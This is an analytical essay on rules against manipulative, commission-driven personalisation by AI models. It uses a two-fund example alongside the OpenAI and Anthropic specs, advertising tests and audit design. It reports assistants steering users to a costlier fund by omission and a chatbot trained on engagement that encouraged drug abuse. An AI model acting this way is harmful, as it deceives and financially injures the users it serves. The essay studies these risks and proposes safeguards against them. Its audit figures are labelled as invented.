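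Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models get much more freedom. In another of the Spec's examples, a shop called Acme tells its agent not to bring up other stores or their products, and OpenAI treats obeying as correct. The company behind Fund B could give its own agent the same instruction about Fund A. OpenAI noted that its usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception. It also wanted to keep outside customisation from making ChatGPT itself omit information in ways that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

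OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. A model that understands people's values is also better equipped to use them to sell, so the new section on memory and personal context matters here. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade publication KIberblick, the model should distinguish what users said from what it inferred, and shouldn't use context just because it's available. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. If they ask how the model used their context, it should answer fully and accurately.

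Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the fundamental commitments, including not allowing the models to be used for manipulation, are unchanged. The ranking of instructions is also essentially the same. A Taiwanese news report, 林's *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026), adds that businesses can still explicitly ask a model to take a particular viewpoint, so Acme's instruction would probably still be acceptable. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. An example about a true but selective sales pitch would have been more useful.

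Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, permits appeals to emotion or self-interest only if they are accurate and relevant. It also suggests a test: if Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it is influencing them, it should suspect that something is wrong. Message 1 passes easily. For message 2, the honest explanation would be "I left out Fund A because you would have bought it", which no adviser would be comfortable saying. However, the test depends on the model's insight into its own behaviour, and a model that had learned from sales to leave out Fund A might be unable to give that explanation. The constitution also lets business customers restrict what Claude does, but not direct it to work against the users it is serving. In February 2026 Anthropic also promised to keep advertising out of Claude, which removes one conflict of interest, though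 the company still has an incentive to sell subscriptions.

Google DeepMind's policy is about much larger harms than the sale of a mediocre fund. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels that call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm at scale.

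### What is known about compliance

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a set of difficult prompts that the company uses to test how well models follow each principle. This is sensible, but users have to trust the company to write and grade the test.

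OpenAI has supported its advertising promises with evidence about users' reactions. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that ads had no impact on the company's measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. These results can't show that answers are independent of advertisers, because a successful hidden bias might also leave trust intact. In Sabour's experiment, most people whose assistants were working against them still found those assistants helpful.

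Outside researchers have begun to study ads on ChatGPT. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans, not whether the ads affect the answers. Only one of the 15 models in Jiang's tests, an OpenAI model, was stricter with sellers than the Acme example requires.

Companies can also rewrite their own rules. By August 2026, OpenAI was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March (Southern, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026). Some of those changes may well have been improvements, but the pressure to earn more is strong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, and internal documents later projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026 (NYU Stern, *OpenAI's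 New Business Model*, 2026).

### Disclosure and control over the profile

A rule against concealment could require full disclosure of how an AI tailors its answers, including what data it uses and who benefits. Such a rule would prevent little useful adaptation. Anyone could check whether the notice is there, but checking whether it is true is harder. KIberblick suggests asking the model why it personalised an answer, but its explanation may be plausible without giving the real cause. A shop's agent might also decline to answer. The October 2025 Spec allowed a model to refuse to discuss confidential instructions, though it was supposed to refuse rather than lie.

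A right to see, correct or switch off the profile gives users some say over how the assistant uses what they confide in it. ChatGPT already offers part of this for ads. Users can see their ad history and interests, delete the data, or turn personalisation off. People on the free plan can also opt out of ads altogether, but they then get fewer messages a day, and some can't afford to subscribe instead.

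This right is easy to enforce when the profile is a list. A user can delete "values thrift", but the model may infer it again from a question about boiler repairs. An effective off switch would therefore have to stop the model from using past conversations when it recommends products. Testers could check this by loading an account with revealing chats, using the switch, and seeing whether the recommendations still differ from those of an empty account. Correcting a mistake in the profile has a drawback for the user, because it gives the seller better information.

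### Letting values help but not sell

Another rule would let an assistant use inferred values to help a user but not to sell. It targets what Chen and Miotto called hijacking, in which a seller uses someone's devotion to their children to further its own plan. The assistant could still recommend a compatible flash trigger to the camera owner who wanted one, provided that nobody paid for the recommendation.

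But helping and selling overlap, so if Fund A paid a commission, this rule would forbid message 1, even though it is good advice based on what the user cares about. The assistant would also have to ignore a saver's objection to the arms trade whenever a suitable fund paid the assistant's owner, and might recommend something the saver would hate. One compromise is to let the assistant use values that the user states for the purchase, but not values it infers from other conversations. A user who says "I want this for my children" is asking the assistant to take the children into account, which isn't true of a user who only mentioned them while asking about a school timetable.

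Enforcing the ban would require records of which data was used for each recommendation. Enforcement would be easiest if the company kept the memory it uses to help users separate from the system that sells to them. ChatGPT's personalised ads, however, use the same memory.

### Separation and loyalty

Separating paid content from advice is meant to prevent the confusion of roles, in which a user who asks for advice gets a sales pitch. OpenAI has already adopted this rule for its ads. A strict version would require a label and also bar commissions from affecting which products an answer mentions, in what order, or how warmly. A label alone can't ensure this, as Salvi's bookshop experiment showed.

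A good test of whether advertising changes ChatGPT's answers would hold the model and the memory fixed and switch only the advertising. Comparing plans with and without ads is less reliable, because the plans may run different models or remember different amounts. Users lose almost no useful adaptation when ads are kept separate from answers, because the assistant can still use everything it knows to give the best unpaid answer.

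A duty of loyalty goes further because it addresses the betrayal directly. It would require the assistant to recommend what serves the user, by the user's own values, regardless of what its owner earns. The debate over information fiduciaries showed that a broad duty may be too weak to matter or strong enough to threaten the business. A narrower duty looks more workable. It would require an assistant giving advice in its own voice to mention any option it knows of that is clearly better for the user's stated purpose. This duty is easy to apply to the two funds, because only the fee differs. It would seldom apply to novels, because hardly any novel is clearly better for everyone's purposes.

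A loyal assistant must also avoid paternalism. Mowshowitz quotes a warning from the new Spec that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants is substituting its judgment for theirs. An assistant could meet the narrow duty by naming Fund A and its fee, then accept the user's decision if they still chose Fund B.

### Training and vulnerable users

A ban on training AI for sales or engagement alone targets indifference to reasons, the fault that Klenk's account identifies. It would address the therapist chatbot that learned to encourage drug abuse in the few simulated users who rewarded it. Only someone with access to the training records could enforce the ban, because a single reply doesn't show what the developer rewarded. The word "alone" also leaves a loophole, since a developer could technically comply by giving sales 99% of the weight and politeness 1%.

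Sales data have some value, since people often buy things because they suit them. A developer could make the data more reliable by counting a sale only if the buyer would choose the product again after seeing the alternatives and the commission. In the bookshop experiment, some people gave up their book once the researchers had explained which ones were sponsored. Training on that later decision would remove some of the reward for concealment. Those decisions would cost more to collect, and they would probably still miss some regret, because buyers may defend a choice they have already made.

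Stronger protection for vulnerable users is meant to prevent exploitation of the people least able to resist it. The obvious approach is for the assistant to infer who is lonely, in debt or confused, but that information would also help someone exploit them. OpenAI already makes one such inference, withholding ads from accounts that it predicts belong to people under 18. A rule can limit the danger by allowing these inferences only for protection and keeping them out of the sales system. Alternatively, a company can restrict sales by topic, such as debt or bereavement, so that it doesn't have to classify the person, though this would also deny some useful offers to people who aren't vulnerable.

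### Auditing what different users are told

In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model grades the same proof twice, once for a student called Mike and once for a student called Maria, and it should give both the same score. An auditor could test persuasion the same way by creating accounts with different histories, asking the model from each account where to invest €20,000, and comparing the replies.

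Comparing users isn't enough, though. If the assistant leaves out Fund A for everybody, every account gets the same bad advice and the audit finds nothing. The auditor also has to vary the commission. Suppose the audit gives these invented results, where each figure is the share of replies that mention Fund A:

| Account | No commission | Commission on Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty history | 92% | 60% |
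| Thrifty parent | 95% | 40% |

With no money at stake, personal information helps slightly, raising the share from 92% to 95%. The commission lowers it by 32 points for the empty account and by 55 for the parent. The difference between those two drops is the extra harm from knowing the user:

(95 − 40) − (92 − 60) = 23 percentage points

In this example, the assistant is generally biased towards Fund B, and it uses what it knows about parents to make the bias worse. An auditor who looked only at the right-hand column would see the gap between the two accounts but miss the general bias, which is larger and affects both.

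Such an audit needn't be expensive. An auditor needs about 200 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% would take almost 15,000 of each kind. A cheap audit could therefore miss small biases, which could still cost a large group of users a lot of money.

Outsiders can create accounts, but they usually can't move a commission from one product to another, so a regulator would have to require the company to provide a test version. Without one, researchers could compare replies about a product before and after its seller starts paying. They would also need to compare replies about products whose sellers paid nothing during that period, in case the model had changed.

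### What designers can do

Klenk proposes building non-manipulation into a product in three stages, repeated as needed. Designers define manipulation, consult the people affected, and turn the result into technical requirements. He stresses that the definition determines what gets built. His example is a health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." A designer who thinks manipulation is hidden influence might add a notice explaining where the data came from but keep the shaming. One who thinks manipulation is pressure would remove the shaming but allow message 2.

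Klenk also warns against defining manipulation as broadly as possible out of caution, because a broad definition burdens designers with requirements aimed at harmless influence. His approach assumes that someone wants to build a non-manipulative product, although he thinks regulation could give them a reason to. He leaves open how to regulate and how to weigh non-manipulation against other goals.

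The 2024 DeepMind paper by El-Sayed and colleagues focuses on the process of persuasion. Its proposed mitigations include instructing models to avoid manipulation, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to flag manipulative replies, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A classifier could detect message 4 from its wording. To detect message 2, which reads like ordinary advice, it would also need the list of funds, their fees and the commission. It could then apply the narrow duty of loyalty automatically.

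### The case against new rules

Opponents of regulation can argue that the measured effects of personalization are too small to justify restricting a whole industry. In the largest political experiment, personal information added 0.43 points out of 100. This is a serious objection to rules aimed at tailoring, such as the ban on selling with inferred values. It is a much weaker objection to the separation and loyalty rules, which are aimed at steering. The chatbots that promoted a worse index fund or sponsored books had much larger effects without a detailed profile of anyone's values.

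The stakes vary as well, so rules could reasonably be stricter for investments, loans and insurance than for paperbacks.

Another objection is that nobody can comply with a ban on manipulation when philosophers can't agree on what it is. Klenk's health assistant shows that this disagreement matters in practice. But most of the rules above can be applied without defining manipulation. An investigator can establish as fact whether an assistant mentioned the cheaper fund and whether a commission changed its answer. People would still argue about when a product is "clearly better", though less than about when an influence is defective.

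Rules could also make assistants less helpful. A company afraid of fines might stop using memory for any recommendation, and the diver would again have to check which flash trigger fits. That is a good argument against broad bans on personalisation. Separation and loyalty avoid this problem because both let the assistant use what it knows as long as the user benefits.

In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI argued that competition would discourage businesses from putting overly restrictive rules on their users. That seems right when users can see the restriction. Someone whose assistant refuses to discuss competitors can try another one, but the buyer of Fund B never learns there was anything to compare and so has no reason to leave.

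Finally, advertising and commissions pay for free access. This matters because people who can't afford a subscription benefit most. In the fund case, however, commissions are an expensive way to raise money, since the buyer eventually loses about €40 for every euro the owner earns. Clearly labelled ads could raise some of the same money without corrupting the advice.

### The two funds under each rule

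The table assumes that the assistant knows both funds and answers in its own voice, and that only Fund B pays a commission.

| Rule | Wrong it targets | Effect on message 2 | Main difficulty in checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose tailoring and gain | Concealment | Allowed with a notice | Whether the notice is true |
| See, correct or switch off the profile | Loss of control | Loses the line about children | Values the model infers again |
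| No selling with inferred values | Using confidences against the user | Loses the line about children | Tracing which data the model used |
| Separate paid content from advice | Confusion of roles | Forbidden as advice, allowed as an ad | Switching the ads off in a test |
| Narrow duty of loyalty | Betrayal | Must add Fund A and its fee | Deciding what is clearly better |
| No training on sales or engagement alone | Indifference to reasons | Forbids one way of producing it | Access to training records |
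| Extra protection for vulnerable users | Exploitation | Usually allowed | Identifying them without more profiling |
| Audits | Hidden differences and bias | Detected if the auditor varies the commission | Access to a test version |

All of these rules allow message 1, though a disclosure rule would add a notice and a restriction on using values might remove the references to thrift and the children. The same restriction would remove the line about the children from message 2, which would then read: "At 5% growth, Fund B would turn your €20,000 into about €42,200 after fees, more than double." This is still true, but it still leaves out Fund A, and because of that omission a user who followed it would lose the same €7,900.

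The training rule does not cover the message if the owner instructs the assistant to promote Fund B, as the researchers did in several of the experiments. Separation and the narrow duty of loyalty both address the omission of Fund A. Under separation, the assistant cannot leave out Fund A because of the commission, though it might still overlook it by accident. The duty of loyalty requires the assistant to compare the two funds, so it rules out the omission whatever the reason, and an audit can check whether Fund A appears.

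An owner could try to escape the duty of loyalty by limiting the assistant's catalogue to Fund B, so that it had no better fund to recommend. The rule would therefore have to make the assistant disclose the range of products it had considered. British financial advisers who cover only part of the market already have to describe their advice as restricted. If the assistant disclosed at the start that it could only recommend funds that pay its owner, the user would have a good reason to look elsewhere before investing €20,000.
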